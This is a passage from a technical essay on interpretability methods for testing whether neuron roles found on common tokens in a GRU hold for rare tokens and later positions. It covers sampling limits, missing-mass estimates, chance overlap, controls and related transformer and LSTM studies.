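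Repeated samples of one token also count as only one token when the claim is about other tokens. In the worked case, the projection of storing neurons used 500 samples of each of ten tokens. The 500 samples of "i" come from different lines, so they help to show that the role is stable for "i" across contexts, but the sample size for a claim about other tokens is ten. That is too few for the $3/n$ shortcut. The exact formula gives a limit of 26%, which again would be valid only if the ten tokens had been drawn at random. Entering 5,000 into the shortcut would give 0.06%, which is far too low for a claim about tokens.

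The rule also applies within subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, gives the example of separate limits for age and gender groups. For tokens, this would mean separate limits for frequency bands, and each band would need its own sample. Fifty tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary would include only about seven of the rarest 2,900.

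### Estimating what a sample has missed

Some samples have to follow natural frequencies, such as recordings of neurons made while the model processes ordinary text. Rare items will be missing from these samples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the *missing mass* as the total probability of everything that does not appear in the sample, which is the chance that the next item will be new.

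Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published a simple estimate, with credit to Alan Turing for the underlying formula:

$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the sample and $n_1$ is the number of types that appear in it exactly once.

In an invented sample of 20 requests, six are for "the", four for "you", three for "and" and two for "love". The other five are for "river", "moon", "dust", "train" and "isthmus", once each. The estimated chance that the next request is for a token not yet in the sample is the share of requests whose token appears only once, which is $5/20 = 25\%$.

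This works because we can remove one of the 20 requests at random and treat it as the next one to arrive. Its token is new compared with the remaining 19 only if it was one of the five that appeared once, which happens in 5 cases out of 20. Strictly, the estimate is for a sample of 19 rather than 20, but the difference hardly matters once the sample is large.

Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, apply the formula to 30,902 strings of speech sounds. 120 types of string appeared only once, so the estimated missing mass is 120/30,902, or 0.39%. They would expect about 39 of another 10,000 strings from similar speech to be of a type not yet seen.

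This estimate is unnecessary for single tokens in the worked case, because the vocabulary is known and its occurrences can be counted. It is useful for combinations, such as token-position pairs, when the full training data are private or too large to count. If a test on 10,000 random requests included 2,300 pairs that appeared only once, about 23% of future requests would be for a pair that the test had never tried. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about $0.62/n$, so the typical error for 10,000 requests is less than 0.8 percentage points.

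That precision depends on independent draws, but words in a text often repeat close together. A rare word in a song's chorus may appear six times in that song. In a sample of whole songs, it would not count as a word seen once, so the estimate would be too low. Gale and Sampson consider the effect negligible for their speech data but advise checking it in each new field. Drawing lines from many songs reduces the problem.

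The formula fails on a sample chosen by frequency. Each of the 50 most common tokens appears many times, so $n_1$ is zero and the formula estimates a missing mass of zero, but the true figure is 52%.

A small missing mass can also include many types, and the method does not count them. In a strict Zipf vocabulary, the rarest 2,900 types together make up only 1.5% of the mass.

### Neurons that never activated

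A well-known result about neurons in transformers shows how a claim can go further than the text it was tested on. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The neurons in this study are units in a transformer's feed-forward layers, not coordinates of a recurrent hidden state, and each is either active, with a positive value, or exactly zero. The researchers ran the models on more than 20 million tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, legal texts and computer code, and found that many neurons were never active. These "dead" neurons made up over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model.

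Voita and colleagues allow that the neurons they call "dead", a word suggesting that nothing could activate them, may instead respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Their other findings make this plausible. In the largest model, 5,351 of the neurons that did activate responded almost exclusively to a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "school" and "Schools". Such a neuron would have looked dead if its word had been missing from the 20 million tokens in the sample.

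By the rule of three, zero activations in 20 million tokens would put a neuron's activation rate below 0.15 per million tokens if the tokens were independent draws. Neighbouring tokens in a text are related, so the real upper limit is higher. Even at 0.15 per million, the neuron would activate 15,000 times in a training corpus of 100 billion tokens, which might be enough for training to give it a role.

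The result also depends on position. While looking at dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some neurons that were active only at the first few positions of a text. If they had started recording at position 100, they would have classed these as dead too.

The finding is sound for those 20 million tokens, but shortening it to "most neurons in these layers do nothing" makes it doubtful.

### Writing the scope into the claim

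A claim about a neuron's role should state its scope in the same sentence, because readers who repeat a finding tend to leave out a limitation given three pages away. Words such as "common" and "rare" are too vague to define that scope. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that affect the prediction of rare tokens in large language models, excludes the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently across its analyses. Its "rare" tokens are therefore those between the common and the very rarest, but a reader who saw only the title might assume the rarest were included. Token frequencies can also be uncertain. GPT-2's training data are not public, so the study estimates token frequencies from a replica of the corpus.

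A precise statement names the trained model, says whether other tokens are supposed to share the neurons or have their own, and gives the tokens and positions tested, with coverage by type as well as by occurrence. It also includes the result that supports the role and the inputs on which nobody has tested it. For the storing neurons of the worked case, it could read:

Lee and colleagues trained GRU models on lines from books and lyrics. In these models, each of the 50 most common tokens has its own set of storing neurons for requests at positions 1 to 13, and each set makes up 15% to 25% of the hidden state. Setting these neurons to zero one step before the output cuts accuracy to 10.7% on lyrics and 20.0% on books. The 50 tokens are 0.25% of the vocabulary and 48% of the data. There are no published tests of whether the other 19,950 tokens have such sets or whether the known sets still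 work at later positions.

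## Designing the test: fixed neurons, comparison sets and interventions

Two tests can show whether a neuron role holds on new inputs or where it stops holding. In a *transfer test*, researchers intervene on exactly the neurons found in the analysed range while the model processes new inputs, which gives evidence about the shared-neuron claim. In a *refit test*, they repeat the search on the new inputs and compare the resulting neurons with the original ones to get evidence about the own-neuron claim.

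Fixing the neuron set and the definition of success before seeing the results on rare tokens keeps a researcher from adjusting either one until the role seems to hold.

### Write down the neurons and the prediction

The researcher first records the trained model, the index of each neuron in the set, the intervention, the step at which it occurs and the predicted effect. For a set of 100 counting neurons, the researcher might predict that replacing their values with those from two steps earlier will make the requested token appear exactly two steps late in at least 80% of runs. The researcher also records which inputs the test will use and what result would count as failure.

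Without this record, there are many ways to get a finding by chance. Sellam and colleagues warn that searching over many neurons and hypotheses leads to false positives. If none of 500 neurons had anything to do with a role, a test at the usual 5% significance level would still pick out about 25 of them. Every extra definition of "rare" or type of intervention increases the risk of false positives.

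The prediction also has to be precise. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a theory earns confidence when it correctly predicts data nobody has seen yet, and that AI researchers rarely make such predictions. Almost any disturbance would confirm a prediction that the output will change, but a prediction that the right token will come two steps late is much less likely to come true by accident.

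Sellam and colleagues also describe a preliminary check, modelled on randomised trials. To check neurons that supposedly detect conjunctions, they replace "and" with another conjunction, such as "or", or with a different kind of word, such as "chicken". The neurons' values should change more for "chicken". For storing neurons, replacing the requested "moon" with "dust" should change the values a lot, while replacing a word in the preceding line should hardly change them. This check only requires reading the neurons' values, so a researcher can run it on thousands of tokens. It doesn't show that the model uses the neurons, so the intervention has to follow.

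The record should also include the replacement values. If the intervention sets neurons to their average values, the averages for a rare-token test should come from rare-token runs, because averages over common-token runs might put the model in a state that it never reaches with a rare token.

### Divide the inputs and check the model

The next step is to group the inputs by token frequency in the training data and by position. In the worked case, the frequency groups could be the 50 analysed tokens, ranks 51 to 5,000, and ranks 5,001 to 20,000. The position groups could be 1 to 13, 14 to the longest position in training, and later positions. Combining them gives nine groups. The test should start with groups that differ from the analysed range only in frequency or only in position, because a failure on rare tokens at late positions could be due to either.

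The test also needs lines that the original search never used, covering the same 50 tokens and 13 positions. The search selected neurons that did well on particular runs, so their effect will usually be somewhat smaller on new ones. Without this comparison, a researcher might mistake that ordinary decline for a failure on rare tokens.

Within each group, as in the whole vocabulary, every token type should have the same chance of selection.

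Before intervening, the researcher measures the model's accuracy in every group. The interventions then use only requests that the model gets right, because a result such as "the token comes two steps late" has no clear meaning if the model would never have produced the token without the intervention. This restriction can make a role look more general than it is. If the model is right on 60% of requests in a group and the role holds on 95% of those, the role accounts for 57% of the group. The report should give both the 95% and the 57%.

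### Test the original neurons, then search again

The transfer test must apply the recorded intervention to the recorded neurons in each group, with the same timing relative to the output. If the original experiment zeroed the storing neurons one step before the output, the test for a request at position 18 should zero them at step 17.

A useful control replaces the *whole* hidden state with the state from two steps earlier. In the worked case, the words the decoder receives hardly affect where it places the token, so this should delay the token by two steps almost every time. If it doesn't, the problem is in the test, not the choice of neurons.

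The refit test uses the same search method, number of runs and set size as the original search. The researcher searches for neurons in one half of the new runs and intervenes on them in the other half, so that the new neurons are also tested on inputs that were not used to select them.

Two searches on common tokens, each with a separate sample of runs, show how repeatable the search is. If the two searches have only 60 of their 100 neurons in common, an overlap of 58 between a common-token set and a rare-token set is not evidence that the model uses different neurons for rare tokens.

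Low overlap can also be misleading. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the search may keep either one, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. The researcher should therefore test each set on the inputs used to find the other. If both sets work on both groups of inputs, they are probably parts of one larger set, even if they share few neurons.

### What to expect by chance

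Suppose that two sets $A$ and $B$ each contain a share $p$ of $n$ neurons and have nothing to do with each other. Each member of $A$ then has a probability $p$ of also being in $B$, so the sets share about $p^2 n$ neurons. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neurons by the number that belong to at least one of the sets:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \approx \frac{p^2 n}{2pn - p^2 n} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

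With $p = 0.2$, the sets share 20% of their members by chance, and the Jaccard index is $0.2/1.8 = 0.11$. Lee and colleagues give limits of 15% and 25% for storing neurons, and the chance Jaccard values for sets of those sizes are 0.08 and 0.14.

In a hidden state of 500 neurons, two random sets of 100 share 20 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6. About 95% of random pairs share between 13 and 27, so an overlap of 25, a quarter of each set, is within the range expected by chance.

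The limit is higher when a researcher picks the best of many comparisons. If someone compared the storing set for "isthmus" with 50 known sets and reported only the closest match, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 28.

Even an overlap well above chance may have little to do with the role, because some neurons may have large values for nearly every token and so turn up in any search. The overlap between the sets for two common tokens, such as "moon" and "dust", is therefore a more realistic baseline for "isthmus" than the overlap between random sets.

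Interventions need random comparison sets too. The researcher draws, say, 200 random sets of 100 neurons and applies the same intervention to each. If the original set had no special role, the probability that it would have a larger effect than all 200 is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%.

A random fifth of the hidden state contains about a fifth of the original neurons, so zeroing it may have some effect because of that overlap. A second batch of random sets, drawn only from the other 400 neurons, avoids this. The random sets should also change the hidden state by about as much as the original set does, because zeroing a neuron with a value of 0.9 changes it more than zeroing one with a value of 0.1. The outputting neurons, for example, tend to have values close to −1 or 1.

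### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | What one may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer succeeds | The original neurons have the same role on the tested inputs. | Whether the role holds in other groups, and whether further neurons contribute |
| Only refit succeeds | The model has neurons with this role for the new inputs, but the original set is not enough. This supports the own-neuron claim and counts against the shared-neuron claim. | Whether both sets belong to one larger set |
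| Neither succeeds, though the output is right | The model does the task without any small set that this search could find. | Whether it uses another mechanism, spreads the role over more neurons, or has a small set that the search missed |
| The output is wrong | The inputs give no evidence about how the model does the task, because it doesn't do it. | Which part failed. The role still stands in the analysed range. |

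This example, with **invented numbers**, shows how the table might apply. A GRU with 500 neurons has been trained on requests up to position 20. The 50 most common tokens share one set of 100 counting neurons, identified at positions 1 to 13. As before, the prediction is that setting these neurons back by two steps delays the token by exactly two steps in at least 80% of runs. The test starts at position 3 because earlier requests leave no room to go back two steps.

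| Inputs (invented) | Model right | Late by two steps: original set | Late by two steps: refit set | Late by two steps: random sets | Neurons shared by original and refit sets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tokens, positions 3–13, fresh lines | 98% | 97% | 97% | 2% | 82 | Benchmark |
| Common tokens, positions 14–20 | 96% | 94% | 95% | 2% | 76 | Transfer succeeds |
| Ranks 51–5,000, positions 3–13 | 97% | 31% | 92% | 2% | 24 | Only refit succeeds |
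| Ranks 5,001–20,000, positions 3–13 | 91% | 9% | 12% | 3% | 22 | Neither succeeds |
| Common tokens, positions 21–40 | 6% | – | – | – | – | Output is wrong |

At positions 14 to 20, the original neurons work almost as well as in the benchmark, so the researcher may conclude that they also count at these positions for the 50 common tokens.

For tokens ranked 51 to 5,000, the original set falls far short of the 80% threshold, while the refit set passes it. The two sets share 24 neurons, which is within the range for random sets. But the original set delays the token in 31% of runs, compared with 2% for random sets, so its neurons seem to contribute to the count for these tokens too. The researcher should report the 31% as well as the label "fails", then test the refit set on common tokens.

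For the rarest tokens, replacing either set of neurons has little effect. If replacing the whole hidden state still delays the token in 97% of runs, the intervention itself works, and the researcher can try larger sets. If it took 400 of the 500 neurons to delay the token reliably, the model would appear to spread the count over most of its hidden state for these tokens.

The model gets only 6% of requests right at positions 21 to 40. A claim that these neurons control the timing of every request would not hold at these positions, but the claim about positions 1 to 20 would be unaffected.

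### Early warnings from transformers

The procedure is elaborate because a result that looks clear on common inputs may not hold on other data. Most of the evidence for this comes from transformers, where researchers have repeatedly seen clear results change with the data.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of individual neurons in BERT, a transformer language model, by collecting the ten sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. In questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, it responded to dated historical events. In novels, the top sentences described people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

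Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets chosen by a single neuron, 82% of those chosen by a random combination of neurons, and 14% of those drawn at random. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in almost any direction will resemble one another. If the researchers had compared single neurons only with randomly drawn sentences, a reader might have concluded that individual neurons were special.

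Neurons tied to one token may be more stable. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for neurons that promote a specific next token, and each of its sets of test prompts comes from at least two kinds of text. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text. The argument might also apply to storing neurons, since they are tied to a token too. A researcher could check this by running the transfer test separately on books and lyrics.

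Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a related problem when researchers replace a model's internal values with a simpler version. They trained transformers on bracket languages and code completion, then simplified them by methods such as clustering. The simplified models matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on tests that required systematic generalisation. Sometimes the original model generalised and the simplified one failed, and sometimes the simplified one did better.

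One way to simplify a model is to keep only its top principal components, the directions in which its internal values vary most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) applies this method to a simple network. With only two components, the network still identified an easy feature of its input perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until it had at least four.

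A set of neurons found on 50 common tokens is also a simplification. The search keeps the neurons that best separate those tokens and discards the rest, which might include neurons the model needs to distinguish rare tokens such as "isthmus" and "estuary". No study has shown this for a GRU, but a high score on common tokens would not rule it out.

### Results on familiar and unseen inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied the problem on a larger scale by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training strings fitted two rules. Under the *counting* rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing as opening brackets. Under the *nesting* rule, each closing bracket must also have a matching earlier opening bracket. A string such as (()) passes both rules and (() fails both,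 so the training data did not distinguish between the rules. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as )(, which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed widely on unseen ones. Some applied the counting rule and some came close to the nesting rule. Another 18 called a string valid if it began with an opening bracket, a rule that appeared only on unseen strings. This rule would have misclassified half of the invalid strings in the familiar data, so the models cannot have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the models suppress it on familiar inputs. Their hypothesis fits the fact that all 18 were single-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove unneeded parts.

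A study of these 18 models on familiar strings alone could have been completely accurate and still missed the rule that governed their behavior on unseen strings. This is why a refit test is useful for a GRU even when the original neurons have a clear role on common tokens.

Li and colleagues also looked for attention heads that track where a string breaks the nesting rule. Heads that did this on familiar strings still did so on unseen strings 77% of the time. One type of head attends to the violations if the string ends in violation and to the other brackets if it does not. Every unseen string ends with equal counts, not in violation, so a researcher would have predicted that these heads would attend to the other brackets, but 25% of them consistently attended to the violations instead.

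The interventions gave even less consistent results. Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, which removes any such pattern. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on unseen strings rose substantially in some models and fell substantially in others. The two effects correlated at only 0.24 across models. Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup parts that compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unseen ones. They conclude that an intervention with no effect is weak evidence against a mechanism.

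When choosing which neurons to test, a researcher might discard those that have no effect when zeroed on common tokens. These neurons may still matter for rare tokens, so keeping a list of them allows the researcher to test them later.

The study also gives some support for generalising from familiar data. Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with a tracking head on familiar strings leaned towards the nesting rule on unseen strings. But models with one type of tracking head followed the rule *more* closely after the intervention, so these heads predicted the behaviour even though they weakened it. In a second task, turning English statements into questions, 79 models showed no such reversal, and disabling the relevant heads changed the results by less than a percentage point.

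### Evidence that causal features travel better

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that interventions on familiar inputs can reveal more about unseen ones than Li and colleagues' results might suggest. They asked which internal features of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, best predict whether its answer is correct after the inputs change. Their causal features are internal values that change the answer in the expected way when a researcher replaces them.

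Their best method is an intervention that inserts the causal feature from a new run into several runs that the model is known to handle well. If those runs then give the new run's answer, the method predicts that this answer is correct. It performed best in 8 of 10 tests on changed inputs and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

One of the tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, and the changed version uses a different currency format. Scores of 0.5 are chance and 1 is perfect:

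| Method | Familiar format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Classifier on causal features | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Inserting causal features into other runs | 0.907 | 0.856 |

Both classifiers look better than the intervention on familiar inputs, but they lose most of their advantage over chance when the currency changes. Reading causal features with a classifier helped only a little in this task, beating a classifier on background features in seven of the ten tests. The results therefore support intervening on causal features more strongly than merely locating them.

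The method has limits that would also apply to a GRU. It requires a good prior idea of the mechanism. Huang and colleagues had only a partial idea of the mechanism for familiar multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and there the method predicted correctness no better than the model's own confidence did. Some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. Storing neurons could also predict correctness poorly if the model stores "isthmus" correctly but then fails to output it.

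The two studies are compatible because they test different changes. Huang and colleagues mostly altered details that were irrelevant to the task, such as the currency, and the model still answered most questions correctly. Li and colleagues used strings on which two previously equivalent rules gave different answers. Requests for rare tokens within the trained range seem closer to the first case, since the task is the same and the model usually succeeds. Positions beyond the trained range may be closer to the second, because training did not determine what the model should do there. This is only an analogy, which researchers would have to test.

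The general question remains open. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to predict from a model's internals whether it will still solve a mathematics problem after the problem's details change. On a sample of the data, a classifier using the model's internal values was right 58% of the time and one using the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

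### What carries over to recurrent models

The procedure's logic does not depend on the architecture. Chance overlap is the same for any two sets of neurons, and searching many units produces false positives in GRUs and transformers alike. Sellam and colleagues developed their check mainly for recurrent networks.

The worked case lacks a swap test, in which a researcher inserts values from one run into another. If "isthmus" and "moon" have different storing sets, a researcher swapping from an "isthmus" run into a "moon" run should copy the values of the neurons in both sets. Otherwise, some of the neurons that hold "moon" would keep their values, which would conflict with those copied for "isthmus".

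The numbers for attention heads, including the 77%, can't be assumed to apply to GRU neurons, because the two kinds of unit are so different. Nobody has measured how often a GRU neuron keeps its role on unseen inputs.

According to *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), interventions suggest that the transformers it studied recompute a count from the earlier tokens at every step instead of carrying a running total. Such a model could recover from an intervention on one step by counting again. A GRU without attention has no access to the earlier tokens, so a change to its counting neurons passes to every later step and may grow or fade. In a test at late positions, the researcher should therefore intervene on the random sets at the same step as the original set, with the same number of steps left before the output. Otherwise, a difference in their effects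 could reflect how long each disturbance has lasted.

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the bracket task. Every LSTM that learned the familiar data got above 60% on the unseen strings when scored by the nesting rule. None adopted the counting rule, which 24% of the transformers followed perfectly. This fits earlier findings that recurrent networks favour nested structure, and it might mean that recurrent models vary less than transformers in how they treat unseen inputs, at least on this task. But the LSTMs were also larger, with about 250,000 parameters compared with at most 153,000 for the transformers. The comparison covers only the models' outputs, so it doesn't show whether individual LSTM neurons kept their roles.

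Backup neurons in a GRU are also conjectural. A GRU must fit everything it remembers into one hidden state, which could leave less room for spare copies than a transformer has, but a large GRU with a simple task may have plenty of room. Zeroing the storing neurons in the worked case removed most of the accuracy, so any backups were weak for common tokens. The refit test could show whether the same is true for rare tokens.

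Results may also differ between training runs. Biderman and colleagues note that even high-level findings can depend on a model's random starting weights. Li and colleagues trained 15 models for every combination of settings, and changing only the starting weights or data order sometimes moved accuracy on unseen strings by more than 90 percentage points. A GRU study should repeat the procedure on several trained models. Neuron numbers have no fixed meaning across models, so the researcher would compare outcomes, for example whether the transfer test succeeds on ranks 51 to 5,000 in all five models or only two.

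## Testing a role on rare tokens

A GRU applies the same recurrent weights to every token, but each token also has weights of its own, which get little training if the token is rare. A role that depends on these token-specific weights is more likely to fail on rare tokens than one that depends only on the shared weights. In the closest direct test so far, which used LSTMs, the hidden units still counted the steps in sequences made up entirely of rare words.

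### How rarity could affect each role

A model represents each input token by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that training usually adjusts. The embedding is the vector $x_t$ in the GRU equations. Each token also has its own weights in the output layer.

Suppose the model in the worked case had trained on a million requests. On a strict Zipf curve, about 95,000 of them would be for the most common token and about 10 for the token at rank 10,000. The rarer token would be just as scarce in the surrounding lines, so training would rarely adjust its embedding.

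The output weights suffer in a different way. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes the output weights $w_v$ of token $v$ in proportion to

$$(y_v - p_v)\, h_t$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gave to $v$, and $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ was the correct token and 0 if not. When "isthmus" is correct, its weights move towards the current hidden state. At every other step, they move slightly away from that step's hidden state. A common token gets many large updates towards the states in which it should appear, while "isthmus" gets only a few, along with a huge number of tiny updates away from other states.

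Storing starts from the token's embedding and outputting ends with its output weights, so rarity affects both roles directly. Rarity could affect counting and triggering less, because every request trains the model's timing, whichever token is requested. This assumes that tokens share their counting neurons. Lee and colleagues describe a separate counting set for each token, and if those sets barely overlap, the counting neurons for a rare token like "isthmus" might also have had little training.

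### Frequent pairs in the weights, rare pairs in the state

A model can also use different mechanisms for common and rare material. The pair "of the" is so common in training text that the model can store it in its weights and predict "the" after "of" without using anything earlier in the text. If a text introduces somebody called Ottoline Birdwhistle, the model can predict the surname after the next "Ottoline" only if its state still holds the pair.

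Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained language models with and without attention on 10 billion tokens. They then looked at the second token of each pair that had appeared earlier in the same text but no more than 1,250 times in the training data. These tokens made up 6.4% of the data but accounted for 82% of the average performance gap between the models with attention and those without.

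One of the models without attention, RWKV, is usually described as recurrent. The table gives its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Repeated rare pairs | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125 million parameters | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| RWKV, 169 million parameters | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| Attention, 360 million parameters | 1.98 | 10.62 |
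| RWKV, 351 million parameters | 3.82 | 10.51 |

RWKV was slightly better on ordinary tokens and much worse on the rare pairs. An attention model with 70 million parameters did better on the rare pairs than a model of another design, Hyena, even though the Hyena model had 1.4 billion.

Those models are now several years old, but newer designs still show the pattern. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, repeated the measurement on four recurrent designs with about 340 million parameters. In its basic form, linear attention keeps a matrix $S_t$ as its state and updates it by

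$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The vector $k_t$ acts as a label for the stored content $v_t$. A later query $q_t$ that resembles the label retrieves the content, along with some interference from everything else stored in the matrix. The four designs add ways to erase old content.

Repeated rare pairs made up 1.7% of tokens in this study, partly because it used a different text collection and tokenizer. On these tokens, the recurrent models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than that of a model with standard attention, so they typically gave the right token a probability 11% to 20% lower. On all other tokens, the difference was between −0.02 and +0.04 nats.

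Lindqvist and Orvieto also compared the first and second mentions of rare tokens. At first mentions, where there is no earlier mention to retrieve, the recurrent models were about as good as standard attention. The gap was largest, at 0.52 to 0.85 nats, when the second mention came at least 512 tokens after the first and had the same preceding token. When the preceding token was different, the gap at that distance was only 0.02 to 0.20 nats. Rarity alone therefore explains little of the deficit, which arises mainly when the model has to retrieve a rare token from far back after seeing the same preceding token again.

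A single layer with the state size used in these language models learned to retrieve 3,442 of 4,096 random pairs when trained directly on that task, so the state was large enough. Ordinary training seems to reward this kind of retrieval too little for a model to learn it. In the last 20% of training, repeating sentences within the text and giving more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context closed the long-distance gap on rare pairs, but made general language modelling slightly worse.

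Both studies measured outputs, so neither shows which neurons hold a rare pair. They also define rarity by pairs, and two common words can form a rare pair. In the worked case, the model has to hold even a common token in its state, because the request changes from line to line. It also holds only one requested token, usually for about a dozen steps. The memory problem in these language models is therefore a weak reason to expect the storing neurons to fail on "isthmus".

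Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, looked more directly at what a recurrent state retains. They froze Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and trained a second network to reconstruct the input text from the final state. In one example, the second network reconstructed the number 42 as 57. On 256-token pieces of news text, the reconstructions left out 50.8% of numbers for the smallest model and 22.7% for the largest. Types of words that were rarer in Mamba's training data tended to be lost more often.

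This is a correlation, and it has exceptions. The 50 tokens omitted most often include ordinary words such as "however" and "further", and that list excludes tokens that occur fewer than 100 times in the test data. The second network is also a language model, so it can fill gaps with likely words, which could make common tokens look better remembered than they are.

### Why 95% accuracy can mean nothing for a rare token

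In the worked case, the first stage of the search requires a linear classifier to exceed 95% accuracy on its training data. With only a few examples, the classifier can reach 100% even if the labels are random.

Suppose the hidden state has $d$ neurons and there are $n$ recorded states $h_1, \dots, h_n$, each labelled $y_i = 1$ or $y_i = -1$. A linear classifier has a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, and it separates the states perfectly if it satisfies

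$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

These are $n$ equations with $d + 1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and $b$. If $n$ is at most $d + 1$ and the states are in general position (avoiding special arrangements such as three points on a line), a solution exists for *every* choice of labels. When $d = 2$, for example, a straight line can split any three such points into any two groups. A line may not be able to split four points, for example when they are the corners of a square and each pair of opposite corners shares a label that differs from the other pair's.

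In a GRU with 500 neurons, a linear classifier can separate any 501 states in general position, however they are labeled. If a researcher takes one such state from each of 10 runs that request "isthmus" and 400 that request other tokens, the classifier will be able to reach perfect training accuracy whether or not the model stores the requested token. Even with 1,002 states, half of all possible labelings are perfectly separable by Cover's function-counting theorem, and a 95% threshold is easier to reach than 100%.

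Adding many runs of other tokens may not help if "isthmus" still has very few. Suppose one "isthmus" state and a million other states each consist of 500 independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. With the "isthmus" state as the weight vector, its own score is the sum of 500 squares, which is about 500. The other states score around 0 with a standard deviation of about 22, so the highest of the million is only about 110. A threshold of 250 separates "isthmus" from all of them, even though every number is random. Real hidden states are correlated and behave as if they had fewer dimensions, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

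Taking many steps from each run doesn't solve the problem either, because the storing neurons' values hardly change between steps. Taking 12 steps from each of 10 runs gives much closer to 10 independent examples than 120.

Recursive feature elimination, the later part of the search, always returns a set of neurons, even when the labels are meaningless. A refit test on a rare token could therefore produce a "storing set" of the expected size that is pure noise. Shuffling the labels among the runs and repeating the search can detect this. If accuracy with shuffled labels also exceeds 95%, the original accuracy is not evidence of a real storing set.

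### Requesting a rare token on purpose

In the worked case, rare tokens are easy to test because the researcher can request any token in the vocabulary. Natural data may contain only a few requests for "isthmus", but the researcher can append "isthmus" and a position to as many lines as needed. Using 1,000 lines and each position from 1 to 13 gives 13,000 runs.

The researcher then divides the lines into two halves, using one to search for neurons and the other to measure accuracy. Dividing the runs instead would put the same line in both halves, and the classifier could improve its accuracy by recognising that line. For comparison, the researcher should also insert requests for other rare tokens at the same positions in the same lines. If all the comparison tokens were common, the classifier might learn to detect rare tokens in general, which would look like storage of "isthmus".

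Almost any network's state will reflect "isthmus" right after the model has read it, so a better test of storage is whether the classifier can still recognise the token from the state at step $T-1$, just before the output. With equal numbers of "isthmus" and comparison runs, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If accuracy is 95% on 400 held-out runs, each from a different line, the standard error is about 1 percentage point.

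Artificial requests differ slightly from those in training, where the requested token always came from the real next line. Training may never have included a request for "isthmus" after a line about heartbreak. If a classifier trained only on artificial runs also recognises "isthmus" in the few natural ones, the artificial runs are probably a fair substitute.

More runs improve the measurement without giving the model more training. If the model's embedding of "isthmus" is poor, 13,000 runs will show this more clearly. They still count as only one token in a claim about rare tokens in general, and they don't replace the intervention.

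### LSTMs tested only on the 100 rarest words

Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, came closest to testing a neuron role on rare tokens. They trained LSTMs to read a sequence and then output its middle token. In a sequence of 300 tokens, the model must detect the middle, store that token and ignore the rest. The task involves counting and storing, as in the worked case.

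The researchers trained models on six kinds of sequence, from uniformly random words to ordinary English text, and tested every model on sequences containing only the 100 rarest words in the 10,000-word vocabulary. Models therefore could not benefit from having learned to exploit common words or phrases.

In every case, accuracy was at or near 100% up to a certain sequence length and then dropped sharply. The table shows this length for models with 50 hidden units.

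| Training sequences | What they have in common with English | Longest length recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Words drawn uniformly at random | Vocabulary only | 10 |
| English text with its words shuffled | Word frequencies | 20 |
| Shuffled chunks of 5 or 10 words | Frequencies and short phrases | 40 |
| Shuffled chunks of 50 words | Frequencies and longer passages | 60 |
| Ordinary text | Everything | 160 |

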